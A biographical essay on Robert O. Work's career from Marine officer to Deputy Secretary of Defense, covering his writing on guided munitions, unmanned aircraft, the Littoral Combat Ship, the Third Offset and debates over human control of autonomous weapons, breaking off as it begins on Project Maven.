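# Robert O. Work: from Marine officer to Deputy Secretary of Defense and vice chair of the US commission on AI

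## Marine officer and defence analyst, 1974–2009

Robert O. Work (born 1953) is an American defence official and analyst who served 27 years in the US Marine Corps and was later Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, from 2014 to 2017. In that post he pushed the US military towards artificial intelligence and unmanned systems, an effort he called the Third Offset. He also approved Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone video, and then served as vice chair of the federal commission on AI. He had worked out much of the reasoning behind these efforts by 2009, in studies of missiles, fleets and carrier aircraft.

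### The Marine Corps

Work earned a biology degree at the University of Illinois and trained there in the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which prepares students to become Navy and Marine officers. He was commissioned as a second lieutenant in 1974 and went into the artillery. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) credit the artillery with giving Work a professional understanding of military technology. The Marine Corps does not have the Navy's or the Air Force's reputation as a technical service, but artillery is its most technical branch. Their explanation is plausible, but many other artillery officers had the same training without taking much interest in robots, and Work's later postings probably contributed as much.

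He commanded at every level from platoon to battalion, including an artillery battery, and ran the Marine base at Camp Fuji in Japan. He earned a master's degree in space systems operations at the Naval Postgraduate School and two others, one in systems management and one in international public policy. According to the Department of Defense's *Robert O. Work* (2015), he served as director of operations and exercise support at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs US spy satellites.

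Work was the first head of the Commandant's Strategic Initiatives Group, a small staff that advised the Marine Corps' top officer. His last Marine post was as military assistant and senior aide to Richard Danzig, the Secretary of the Navy. He retired as a colonel on 1 September 2001, ten days before the attacks on New York and Washington. Within a few years, the Pentagon was focused mostly on counterinsurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq.

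Work went to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington defence think tank, and wrote about a different kind of war. Biographies disagree about when he started, but 2002 is the best-supported date. The biography carried by Government Executive and The Cipher Brief's *Former Deputy Secretary of Defense* both give that year. The Department of Defense says only that he joined after retirement, which is easy to read as 2001. Gentile and colleagues count nine years at CSBA before he left in 2009, which would mean he arrived in 2000, while he was still in uniform.

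### Guided munitions and battle networks

Most of what Work wrote at CSBA, and most of what he did in office afterwards, depends on two ideas. The first is the guided munition, which is a bomb, shell or missile that steers itself to its target. Unguided shells become less accurate with distance, so gunners compensate by firing many of them. A guided munition corrects its course in flight, so it can be about as accurate from hundreds of miles away as from close by, provided somebody knows where the target is.

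A guided weapon is no use against a ship that nobody has found, so the second idea is the battle network, the set of linked sensors, command posts and weapons through which a force finds targets, decides and strikes. Soviet theorists called this combination the "reconnaissance-strike complex". According to *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), they meant missiles with guided submunitions, airborne radar that could watch a wide area, and automated command. They thought it could bring the effects of conventional weapons closer to those of weapons of mass destruction.

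American analysts began to speak of a "revolution in military affairs", the idea that sensors, networks and precision weapons would change war as deeply as engines and aircraft had in the First World War. Much of the work on this idea came from the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared US and rival forces over the long run. Andrew Marshall had directed the office since 1973.

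The 1991 Gulf War seemed to prove the worth of these weapons. A US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army within six weeks and lost very few people. William Perry, who had run Pentagon research in the late 1970s, called the result a revolutionary advance in military capability. Gentile and colleagues are more cautious, pointing to later research on how weak the Iraqi army was and how much the coalition owed to its logistics and leadership. The Pentagon had also built the weapons for use against a different opponent.

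After the 1991 Gulf War, US planners got used to moving ships, aircraft and troops close to an enemy and striking precisely, without facing the same threat in return. Anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) weapons threaten that advantage. They include long-range missiles, air defences and other weapons meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region. A country fighting near home can challenge the United States without matching its power worldwide, if it has enough missiles and a good enough battle network to make nearby airfields and waters too dangerous to use. In *20YY*, Work and Brimley (2014) warned of a near future in which both states and non-state groups would have guided munitions and battle networks.

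### The 20XX wargames

CSBA had been working on that problem through wargames before Work arrived. In a wargame, people make the decisions for each side of a simulated conflict, and planners use the game to test plans and weapons. From November 1995 to December 2000 the Office of Net Assessment sponsored a series called 20XX. Vickers and Martinage (2001), in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*, count nine major games and six workshops, with CSBA joining as a subcontractor in late 1996. A game usually took three or four days. Teams of eight to twelve, mostly mid-career officers, played the United States against a "large peer competitor" modelled on a rising China. The designers left the year blank so that nobody would waste time arguing about it, but they had roughly 2025 to 2030 in mind.

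In the scenarios, the competitor invades an independent Siberian republic for its oil and gas, marches into Kazakhstan, or intervenes in an Indonesian civil war. The designers chose these scenarios for the military problems they posed, not for their likelihood, and generally let the competitor strike first.

The competitor could find and sink most non-stealthy surface ships within a few thousand kilometres of its coast, and could hit airfields with waves of ballistic and cruise missiles. The designers therefore gave the American players a force very different from the real one. Submarines, each carrying several hundred missiles, had replaced the aircraft carrier as the main ship of the fleet. Long-range stealthy aircraft, many of them uncrewed, flew most of the air missions. In the heaviest ground units, only one in four of the new combat vehicles carried people. The naval force also included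 a long-range, stealthy, unmanned combat aircraft that flew from carriers.

In the games Vickers and Martinage describe, players were told in advance that nuclear weapons keep wars limited, attack generally beats defence, and survival depends on hiding. The series' best line, "if you can be seen, you can be killed", expresses the last of these rules. Nine games played under that rule can show a lot about how officers adapt to it, but they cannot show that it is true, and Vickers and Martinage acknowledged that their assumptions might turn out wrong. At least one forecast, that short-range artillery would largely disappear from the 20XX battlefield, now looks wrong given how heavily such artillery has been used in Ukraine.

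Work studied the games at CSBA. Gentile and colleagues identify three features that reappear in his later thinking: an opponent with advanced area-denial weapons, fighting in space and cyberspace, and heavy use of unmanned vehicles with some autonomy. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions within set limits without a person directing each one. They think the title of *20YY* echoes the series. An earlier and more concrete trace of the games is the unmanned carrier aircraft that Work argued for in 2007 and 2008, which is nearly the same as the one on the 20XX naval list.

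### The case for an unmanned carrier aircraft

At CSBA, Work focused mainly on the Navy. He started as Senior Fellow for Maritime Affairs and became a vice president in 2007. *Robert O. Work*, a biography from CNAS, the think tank he later headed, credits him with eight major monographs, written alone or with others, and frequent testimony to Congress. He also taught defence analysis at George Washington University. In one report he found the Navy's plan for 313 ships too expensive. Aviation Week's *Obama Nominates Think Tank Analyst For Navy Under Secretary* highlighted that report when he was about to join the department responsible for the plan. He wrote about the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship that he would have to deal with in office.

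Work wrote the carrier papers with Thomas Ehrhard, a CSBA colleague whose doctoral dissertation was on unmanned aircraft in the US armed services. In *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program* (Ehrhard and Work, 2007), they called for carrier aircraft with more range, more persistence (the ability to loiter over a target area) and better stealth. A year later they repeated the argument at book length and added networking to these requirements.

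In *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking*, Ehrhard and Work (2008) put the best striking distance of existing carrier aircraft at 200 to 450 nautical miles, or about 370 to 830 kilometres. The reach of carrier aircraft had fallen sharply in the 1990s, but it was enough at the time because the Soviet navy was gone and the Pentagon was planning for wars against regional powers. By 2008, however, China was building a reconnaissance-strike complex for use at sea, including ballistic missiles meant to hit ships. If carriers had to stay well beyond its reach, their aircraft could no longer get to their targets. Ehrhard and Work wanted an unmanned aircraft with a combat radius of at least 1,500 nautical miles before refuelling.

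The argument about persistence rests on aircrew fatigue, which usually limits carrier missions to a few hours, and to ten at the most, however much fuel a tanker can supply. To keep aircraft over a battlefield round the clock, the Navy has to bring several carriers together, which is unwise within range of an enemy's guided munitions. An unmanned aircraft could stay up for 50 to 100 hours with refuelling, so carriers could spread out and still mass their aircraft over the same target.

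Stealth separated the proposed aircraft from the drones that the US was already buying in quantity. Excluding small battlefield types, American forces had 127 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and 520 in 2006. Nearly all of these flew where nobody could shoot them down. Ehrhard and Work gave the example of the Reaper, an armed drone that cost over $17.3 million. It was too expensive to throw away and would not last long against modern air defences. They reserved the term "unmanned combat air system" for a stealthy aircraft that could operate in defended airspace. Their definition allowed it to be flown by a remote operator, an autonomous flight control system or a mixture of the two.

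Their main example was a crisis in the Taiwan Strait with the nearest carrier at Pearl Harbor, about 4,440 nautical miles away. The carrier would take days to get there, but it could launch its unmanned aircraft as soon as it set sail. Flying at 450 knots and refuelling twice, they would arrive in just over ten hours and could patrol for more than six before needing fuel again.

The figures are consistent. With a radius of 1,500 nautical miles, the aircraft can fly roughly 3,000 on one load of fuel, which takes six hours and forty minutes at that speed. Three loads give at most twenty hours. The journey takes ten hours and the patrol six, which leaves less than four hours to meet a tanker.

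The tanker is the weak point because it has to fly to within a few hours of Taiwan, most likely from an airfield in the western Pacific that A2/AD weapons put at risk. The 20XX designers had seen this problem and gave their American players stealthy tankers, which the United States did not have in 2008. At least one press report, *Naval Combat Drone Could Save Carrier Fleet* (2008), left out the refuelling and listed a range of 1,500 miles and an endurance of 100 hours as though the aircraft could achieve both without it.

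The Pentagon had already considered the idea that Ehrhard and Work were proposing. In 2006 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told the Navy to develop a longer-range unmanned carrier aircraft, and in August 2007 the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $636 million contract to show that one could operate safely from a carrier. But Ehrhard and Work complained that the Navy did not really want such an aircraft. Many carrier pilots insisted that unmanned aircraft "earn their way" aboard. Ehrhard and Work conceded that this was perhaps understandable, since a carrier packs 70 or more aircraft onto 4.5 acres of moving deck and is one of the most dangerous workplaces there is. But they contrasted this attitude with that of naval officers in the 1920s and 1930s, who took for granted that aeroplanes belonged at sea and argued only about how to use them.

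The comparison is good but imperfect, because aeroplanes between the wars had pilots with good reason to fight for them inside the Navy. The unmanned aircraft threatened pilots' standing and, as Ehrhard and Work admitted, had few champions in the department. *Why the Navy Needs Combat Drones* (2008) mentioned rumours of strong resistance in the service.

The budget history only partly confirmed them, because Congress did the most damage. The Navy asked for $239 million for fiscal year 2007. Senate appropriators proposed no funding, House appropriators cut $50 million from the request, and the two chambers settled on $100 million. The first carrier trials slipped from 2011 to 2013. Congress backed full funding the next year, but by then the Navy's own long-range plan had merged the operational aircraft into a future fighter programme for about 2025 and left open whether that fighter would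 carry a pilot.

Ehrhard and Work wanted the Secretary of Defense's office and Congress to overrule the Navy, protect the funding and consider adding money to recover the two lost years. Some think tanks continued to support an unmanned carrier aircraft. Some years later, several of them drew up alternative plans for US forces in an exercise that CSBA described. Each team cut the number of carriers and funded a new unmanned aircraft for those that remained. Two teams chose a stealthy long-range strike aircraft over the Pentagon's programme at the time, which focused more on surveillance.

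By the end of 2008 Work was leading the Navy issues team in President-elect Barack Obama's transition. In 2009, soon after Work and Ehrhard had called the Navy Department's approach "rather timid", Obama nominated him as Under Secretary of the Navy, the department's second-highest post.

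## Under Secretary of the Navy and head of CNAS, 2009–2014

The Senate confirmed Work as Under Secretary of the Navy on 19 May 2009. The Under Secretary is the civilian deputy to the Secretary of the Navy and handles much of the daily management of the Navy and the Marine Corps. In Work's time the two services employed about 900,000 people, including reservists and civilians, and spent roughly $160 billion a year, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Under Secretary does not command ships or troops. He can argue for or against programmes, but the Secretary of the Navy, the Secretary of Defense and Congress can overrule him.

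At his confirmation hearing, Work told senators that the United States was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies". As under secretary, he had some influence over the unmanned carrier aircraft he had called for.

### The F-35 and the unmanned carrier aircraft

In July 2011 Work asked whether the department could buy fewer F-35s, which are stealthy single-seat fighters, or fewer types of them, and spend more on unmanned aircraft. The department was buying the F-35B, which can land vertically, and the F-35C, which flies from large carriers. Work's question followed from his 2008 study with Ehrhard. The F-35C can strike at a little over 600 nautical miles without refuelling, less than half the range they had wanted from an unmanned aircraft. The department kept both versions.

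Northrop Grumman's X-47B, an unmanned, tailless experimental jet, did well in its trials. It first landed on a carrier in July 2013, four months after Work left office, and flew from another carrier that November. The flights showed skeptical carrier pilots that such an aircraft could work on a crowded deck, but the Navy never bought a combat version of the X-47B. Officials argued for years about whether its successor should attack defended targets or mostly conduct surveillance from a distance. In early 2016 the Pentagon settled the argument by making the successor a tanker, now called the MQ-25 Stingray, and Boeing won the contract in 2018.

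Work was Deputy Secretary of Defense when the Pentagon made that choice, so the Navy's pilots were not solely to blame. A tanker helps with the range problem he and Ehrhard had described, because it lets crewed jets fly further, but it does nothing about pilot fatigue, which was half of their case.

Work also criticised Rumsfeld, the former Secretary of Defense, for assuming that the United States would always lead in guided weapons and could therefore beat any enemy quickly. That assumption would justify keeping a small force and spending little on missile defence. Rumsfeld's Pentagon had left the Navy with a new type of warship, and Work became the warship's best-known defender.

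### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship operates in coastal waters and carries equipment that can be swapped for different missions. Work told its history in *The Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), a paper he wrote as Under Secretary and circulated early in 2013. According to the paper, the Navy planned in the late 1990s to give up almost all its small warships. In 2001 Rumsfeld's office quietly told the admirals that it would not support their prized new destroyer unless they added a small ship to their plans.

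Admiral Vern Clark, the new head of the Navy, needed little persuading. The Navy had 316 ships and was about to lose more than fifty ageing destroyers and frigates, while he wanted 375. He needed a ship cheap enough to build in large numbers. The Navy announced the ship in November 2001 without first doing the usual study of alternatives.

Critics have complained ever since that Clark chose a ship and then looked for a use for it. Work called this argument moot even if true, because the Navy needed a cheap ship and war games in the 1990s had shown that small ones would be useful near the shore. But needing a cheap ship does not show that this was the right one, which is the question a study of alternatives is meant to settle. When the Navy later did an analysis, at the insistence of Congress, it found that speeds above 35 knots were unnecessary in most tactical situations, whereas Clark and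 his staff had wanted 40 to 50.

The design separates the hull from its weapons and sensors. Each ship carries one package of equipment at a time, for fighting swarms of small armed boats, hunting diesel submarines or clearing mines. A helicopter and unmanned craft carry out much of the mission, while larger ships in the same battle network provide most of the protection against aircraft and missiles. This suited Work, who judged a ship by what it added to the network. In a January 2011 speech quoted by the USNI Blog, he said that one hull would replace four kinds of vessel, from patrol craft of 350 tons to frigates of about 4,000. According to *SAS12* (2012), he promised in April 2012 that the ship would "kick their ASS", referring to enemy small attack craft.

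High costs nearly ended the programme. Rumsfeld's office wanted three ships for the price of one large destroyer, or $400 million each with equipment, and Clark hoped for $250 million, both in 2005 dollars. The Navy started building before the designs were stable and switched from commercial to naval construction rules partway through. The first two ships each cost more than $750 million in 2010 dollars, without mission equipment. Work admitted that by early 2007 the department had lost all control of the cost of the hulls. He largely blamed the "siren song" of Rumsfeld's doctrine of transformation, which encouraged officials to act like venture capitalists. Competition between the two builders later lowered prices so much that the Navy kept both designs and ordered ten ships of each.

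Work calculated that an equipped ship would now cost $500.8 million on average, only 2 percent above Rumsfeld's limit after inflation. His arithmetic is correct, but that average was more than 60 percent above the price Clark had hoped for, about $307 million in the same dollars. The hulls also cost far more than the Navy had planned in 2004, and Work reached his total only because he expected the mission equipment to cost less. Most of that equipment was not yet ready for service.

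The dispute over survivability was partly about how to define it. At the time, the Navy graded its ships on three levels and designed this one to the lowest, which meant the crew would try to get a damaged ship home rather than fight on. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded that it was "not expected to be survivable" in coastal combat. Work answered that a heavy torpedo exploding under the keel would probably sink a 10,000-ton cruiser just as easily. He also pointed out that the builders had added shock protection and watertight compartments, so the ship could stay afloat with three compartments flooded.

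Work's torpedo example is fair, but it only covers the worst hits. A tougher ship has a chance to keep fighting after a hit from a smaller missile or mine, and Work conceded that the Littoral Combat Ship lacked the internal subdivision to do so. He also said in 2012 that only a submarine could operate in the Taiwan Strait during a war with China. The ship might still have been useful elsewhere, but it was not suited to fighting China, the opponent that worried him most.

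The exchangeable equipment, which was supposed to be the point of the ship, has the worst record. Work expected the packages for countering small boats and mines in 2014 and the one for countering submarines in 2016. The small-boat package came nearly on time, though without the longer-range missile originally planned for it. The Navy cancelled the submarine package in 2022 and declared the mine package ready only in 2023. For years, most of the fleet had very little of this equipment.

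In his paper, Work insisted that the department had no plans to buy substantially fewer than 55 ships. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program* soon mentioned reports that the Secretary of Defense's office had told the Navy to stop at 24 to 32. The Navy eventually bought 35 and, according to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2026), commissioned the last, USS Cleveland, in May 2026.

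By then the Navy had already retired several of the others. Correll (2023), in *Navy mothballs, commissions littoral combat ships back-to-back*, reported that the ships were expected to serve 25 years, but that Little Rock and Detroit had left service before they were ten years old. Coronado served for less than nine years. USS Fort Worth left service in July 2026 after 14 years, and had not been to sea for almost five of those years, according to Dyer (2026) in *San Diego-based USS Fort Worth decommissions after 14 years of service*. The Navy will break it up to keep its sister ships running, as Thomas (2026) reported in *USS Fort Worth to be broken up to sustain remaining Freedom-class fleet*.

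Many ships of the Freedom class, one of the two designs, had a fault in the gear that joins the diesel engines and gas turbines for top speed. The demand for more than 40 knots, which the Navy's own analysis had questioned, therefore reduced reliability as well as raising costs.

StrategyPage also described how the Navy dropped its plan to discard the remaining ships quickly and began upgrading many of them. In 2025, the first ones with mine-hunting equipment arrived in Bahrain to replace old minesweepers. Work had argued that open space and exchangeable parts would let the ships improve over time, which has turned out to be partly true. He had also predicted that they would probably serve out their full lives, but at least eight did not.

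### The argument of *20YY*

Work left the Navy in March 2013 and became chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 22 April, staying for about a year. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, the centre's director of studies, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which CNAS (2014) presented as the first report of a multiyear project on new technology and warfare.

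Work and Brimley begin with the spread of guided weapons. These made up less than 10 percent of the munitions that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly 65 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The results were so lopsided that other countries had good reason to copy the weapons or counter them. China built long-range missiles, and Iran passed guided weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Work and Brimley warned that irregular fighters could make their own by packing small commercial drones with explosives, which Islamic State was doing in Iraq within three years.

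They did not expect wars between great powers to become common, because nuclear weapons make such wars too dangerous. They also rejected the popular phrase "revolution in military affairs", which they associated with the belief that technology would remove the confusion of war and make it short and clean. They predicted that American interventions of every kind would become more costly.

The end of the US monopoly on guided weapons makes numbers important again. When only one side has them, it can win with a small force because most of its shots hit. When both sides do, each must fire enough to overwhelm the other's defences and still have enough left after the other fires back. Firing two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, at a single incoming missile costs the defender too much if the enemy has plenty of missiles.

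American forces, however, were getting smaller. Pay and benefits per active service member had risen by 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and each new generation of crewed ships and aircraft cost more than the last. Work and Brimley concluded that the extra numbers would have to come from machines without crews. Cheap unmanned aircraft or boats could attack in swarms, and enough could get through even if the enemy destroyed many.

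The technology for this was coming mostly from civilian firms, which were now driving progress in computing, robotics and artificial intelligence. During the Cold War the government had paid for much of the research behind stealth, satellites and computer networks, and could keep some control over the results. Relying on commercial technology would save the Pentagon money, but any other country could buy it too and might take the United States by surprise. Work and Brimley gave the example of a Japanese team's success in a Pentagon-sponsored contest for rescue robots in December 2013. Google had just bought the company behind that team, and it soon withdrew the robot from the contest to work on commercial products. They had thought much more about rivals buying civilian technology than about firms not wanting to sell it to the Pentagon.

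They expected that whoever best combined people and machines would win future wars. Their model was a form of chess in which human players use computers. At the time, these teams were thought to beat either humans or computers alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, so the comparison no longer supports the claim, though people may remain useful for longer in war, which is much messier than chess.

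### Human control and the risks of autonomy

Work and Brimley thought people would keep their advantage for some time in decisions that are ambiguous or depend on context. Machines would do better at simple tasks, where speed is critical or where the link to a human operator might fail. They also wrote that humans would probably need to stay involved in fewer cases over time. It was already possible to build autonomous weapons for uncluttered surroundings, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Israel had the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars without human supervision, and the United States had nothing comparable.

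They read Pentagon policy as requiring a human decision before any offensive use of lethal force. But the 2012 directive they cited calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons after a special review.

Work and Brimley described a future battle in which a swarm jams and deceives the enemy's defences by itself and sends target positions to human controllers, who can authorise lethal attacks. But they also wanted swarms because these could react much faster than human operators, and a swarm that has to wait for permission before each attack loses some of that speed. If one person instead approves a whole mission in advance, the machines make many of the important decisions. They wrote of "mission-level control" without saying how much a controller would have to know or approve.

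They were more specific about the danger of accidental war. Over decades, crews of ships and aircraft had developed habits that helped keep tense encounters from escalating, but unmanned machines had no such history. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew towards the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and Japan sent up fighters. Work and Brimley thought the chance of miscalculation in such places "quite high" and called for new norms of behaviour. They also warned that hackers might take over unmanned systems, and that the spread of guided weapons would give each side more reason to strike first.

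In *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age* (2014), the legal scholar Matthew Waxman called the study provocative and took a particular interest in autonomous weapons and the problems new technologies pose for the law of armed conflict. Work and Brimley acknowledged that there would be moral debates, but they did not devote a section to the law of war. They also did not address the case for a ban on autonomous weapons, though a coalition of campaign groups had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the same week Work started at CNAS.

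One reason is that they considered the change inevitable. In a companion article for War on the Rocks, Brimley and his colleague Paul Scharre argued that the robotics revolution would happen whether or not the United States moved first. This argument is convincing for drones and software, which many countries can buy or make. It is weaker for letting machines kill without human approval, because governments can refuse to allow this even when they have the technology. In 1995, for example, they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But it is hard to check that a rival has refused too, since a weapon with a human in control may look exactly like one without.

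CNAS later called *20YY* the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset. On 7 February 2014, sixteen days after the report came out, Obama nominated Work as Deputy Secretary of Defense, a post in which he could act on its ideas.

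## Deputy Secretary of Defense, 2014–2017

The Senate confirmed Work as Deputy Secretary of Defense on 30 April 2014, and he took office the next day. The deputy is in effect the Pentagon's chief operating officer, who runs the department day to day and works out how to divide an annual budget of about $600 billion, while the secretary advises the president and deals with Congress and foreign governments. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) reports that Work saw his primary job as building a spending programme to fit the secretary's strategy. He had far more say over money than he'd had at the Navy.

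Work served under three secretaries. Chuck Hagel left in February 2015, and Ash Carter, himself deputy from 2011 to 2013, ran the department until January 2017. At a farewell ceremony that month, Carter called the deputy's job one of the most challenging and least visible in the Pentagon, according to Pellerin's *Work Receives Praise, DoD Distinguished Public Service Award*. Work liked to compare himself to the goat tethered as bait for the tyrannosaur in *Jurassic Park*.

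Work stayed on after his farewell because James Mattis, President Trump's first Secretary of Defense, asked him to finish a request for extra money for 2017 and the budget for 2018. That work is enough to explain why Mattis kept him, though Hasik took the decision as a sign that Mattis liked the Third Offset, a name Mattis did not use. Work left on 14 July 2017. Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, succeeded him.

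### The $125 billion savings study

In October 2014 Work asked the Defense Business Board, a panel of executives that advises the Pentagon, to look for waste in the department's back offices. The board's consultants found that administration cost $134 billion, or 23 percent of the budget. In January 2015 the board voted for a plan to save $125 billion over five years. Work had good reason to want the savings, because $25 billion a year was about as much as he estimated the Third Offset's new projects received in three years.

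In December 2016 The Washington Post's *Pentagon buries evidence of $125 billion in bureaucratic waste* accused senior officials of suppressing the study for fear that Congress would use it to cut the defence budget. Work had boasted about recruiting corporate experts, then turned against their proposal. The Washington Times (2016) reported that a 77-page summary had disappeared from the Pentagon's website and that the study's advocates could no longer get meetings with top officials.

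Work did not dispute the board's figures on the size of the bureaucracy, but he called the savings "unrealistic". His main reason, also reported in National Taxpayers Union's *Pentagon*, was that the board had misjudged how hard it is to eliminate civil service jobs, partly because members of Congress love having them. He may well have been right about the total, which Drum also doubted in *Does the Pentagon Really Waste $125 Billion on Pencil Pushers?* The citation for Work's farewell award credits him with $7.9 billion in management reforms, about 6 percent of what the board had proposed. But an inflated estimate would justify publishing a rebuttal, not taking the summary offline. Carter, who replaced the board's chairman and had the consultants' results classified, bears more responsibility for that than Work does.

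### The two Cold War offsets

Work got the word "offset" from Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon official who had helped lead the development of stealth aircraft. In a talk posted on YouTube on 22 January 2014, the day *20YY* came out, Kaminski described how the United States had twice used technology to make up for larger Soviet forces. Work watched the video, talked to Kaminski and started calling his own plan the third offset.

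The first occasion was in the 1950s. President Eisenhower asked how many divisions it would take to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and the answer was about 90, far more than he thought the country could afford. Instead, he gave a smaller army battlefield nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The threat became less believable as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal.

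From the mid-1970s, the Pentagon experimented with guided munitions in a battle network meant to destroy Soviet tank formations far behind the front. A project called Assault Breaker tested the idea. In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018), an interview given after he left office, Work said that a Soviet wargame in 1979 had suggested such a network could stop an invasion, and that American tests in 1982 and 1983 convinced Soviet commanders the result was right. He believed this helped end the Cold War without a shot.

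Gentile and colleagues are more careful, noting that nobody spoke of a "First Offset" in the 1950s and that, since the Soviet Union never invaded, nobody knows whether either approach would have worked in battle. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who worked closely with Work, told them that he wanted to inspire people to "think outside the lines", and they concluded that the story's accuracy did not matter. That is reasonable if the story was meant only to motivate people, but Work also used it as evidence that technology could restore a military lead, and that use depends heavily on its accuracy.

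He did not expect the third lead to last as long as the others. He pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Different This Time* that rivals were now catching up much faster and that there was no single opponent like the Soviet Union.

### Why speed mattered

Work gave his fullest account of the military problem in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017). He said that China and Russia could nearly match American battle networks and guided munitions, and that they would have a head start in a war near their borders because most US forces are based in the United States. They had also spent heavily on hacking, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could disable an American network.

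Work wanted to put AI into every part of the American battle network, including supply and repair. For example, when an enemy's mobile missile launcher stopped to fire, software could find it in the sensor data, pass its position to a commander, suggest which weapon to use and help keep that weapon supplied and working. If this takes less time than the crew needs to move, the launcher can be destroyed before it drives away. A consistently faster force can keep doing this while its opponent reacts to a situation that has already changed.

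He also wanted to give small units information that had once gone only to brigades, and to have crewed and uncrewed machines fight together. Another idea, Raid Breaker, dealt with the cost of missile defence, which he and Brimley had worried about in *20YY*. The Pentagon had developed a high-speed projectile for an electromagnetic gun and then found that ordinary guns could fire it too. If it worked against incoming missiles, an attacker would have to fire many more to get through, at much greater expense.

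Gentile and colleagues write that a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, convinced Work that autonomy would be central to the Third Offset. Work did cite the board's advice to put AI and autonomous systems into battle networks. But the board published the study in June 2016, nineteen months after the Third Offset began. Work may have heard the findings early, but he had already argued for robotic warfare in *20YY*, so the board probably strengthened a view he mostly held.

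### Machines and lethal decisions

Work told Eliason that he did not think the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that uses lethal force. His model was Iron Man, a person made more capable by a machine, not the Terminator. He accepted that machines would have to make decisions in cyber defence, electronic warfare and probably missile defence, where attacks come too fast for people to react. He said that humans would always decide in offensive operations, but added that somebody should check again in 30 years.

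Those cases are hard to keep apart because his plan was meant to make attacks faster as well, and waiting for human approval slows them down, as it did the swarms in *20YY*. Work knew that an opponent might respond by removing the person who approves each strike. He thought authoritarian governments might trust an algorithm more than their own officers, and the Soviet Union had planned for an almost fully automatic system.

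In the interview with Manea, Work asked what would happen when a network controlled mainly by people met one controlled mainly by machines, and he had no answer. He also said humans would "generally" stay in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. Being on the loop is a much weaker safeguard when the machine acts in seconds. Work's promise of human control was probably sincere, but nothing in his theory guaranteed it, and a faster enemy would make it much harder to keep.

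Work's view of AI's effect on war also shifted while he was in office. In the interview with Eliason, he said the department was studying how technology affected the character of war, but not its nature. By May 2017, Hasik noted, Work was starting to believe that AI would change the nature of war too.

### Winning over the Pentagon

In June 2014 Work and his aides Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari drew up five lines of effort:

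- **Strategy:** treat China and Russia as competitors and possible enemies, and stop treating them as potential partners.
- **Operational concepts:** get the services to work out new ways of fighting with the new technology.
- **Innovation:** revive a long-range research planning programme from the 1970s.
- **Wargaming:** use games to judge which technologies and concepts were worth having.
- **Information:** decide which weapons to reveal, to deter an enemy, and which to hide for use in a war.

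Hagel announced the plan on 15 November 2014 as the Defense Innovation Initiative. Work later thought he should have kept that duller name, because "Third Offset" provoked more opposition.

Work set up the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel to drive the Third Offset. He chaired it with O'Sullivan and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Fifteen to twenty senior people attended its quarterly meetings. A group known as the Breakfast Club, made up of colonels, lieutenant colonels and civilians of similar rank, met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning to prepare the panel's work. Bajraktari estimated that a third of the group believed in the Third Offset at the start, a third came because they had orders to, and a third were curious sceptics.

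On 9 February 2015 Work sent Pentagon leaders a memo complaining that the department's wargaming had "atrophied". Defense News' *DoD Wargaming Push to Study Tech Capabilities* (2015) reported that he also wanted experts from commercial and defence firms to take part. He asked for games about the next five years, the ten years after that, and the period beyond. The Pentagon moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund, and anyone who wanted a share had to put the results of their games in a common archive. By early 2017 the archive held more than 250 games.

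Work admitted to Eliason that he had been wrong about the decline in wargaming. There had been plenty of it, but the department's leaders did not know about it. The archive was a good remedy. According to Grant, Work also hoped that officers who played the games would persuade themselves of the need for new technology. Games can persuade players this way, but like the 20XX series, they are a poor test of their designers' assumptions.

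Carter conceived and started two organisations that people often associate with Work, who fitted them into his own plan. In 2012, as deputy, Carter founded the Strategic Capabilities Office to find new uses for existing weapons. It turned the SM-6, an air defence missile, into one that could also sink ships. In 2015, as secretary, he created the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) to buy technology from Silicon Valley firms, and he replaced its leaders a year later after a difficult start. The new team typically signed contracts within about 60 days. For $1.5 million, it got Navy commandos a small drone that could map a room before anyone went in.

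### Project Maven

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson gave the example of five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven (and was no relation to Work's successor), said in 2017 that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

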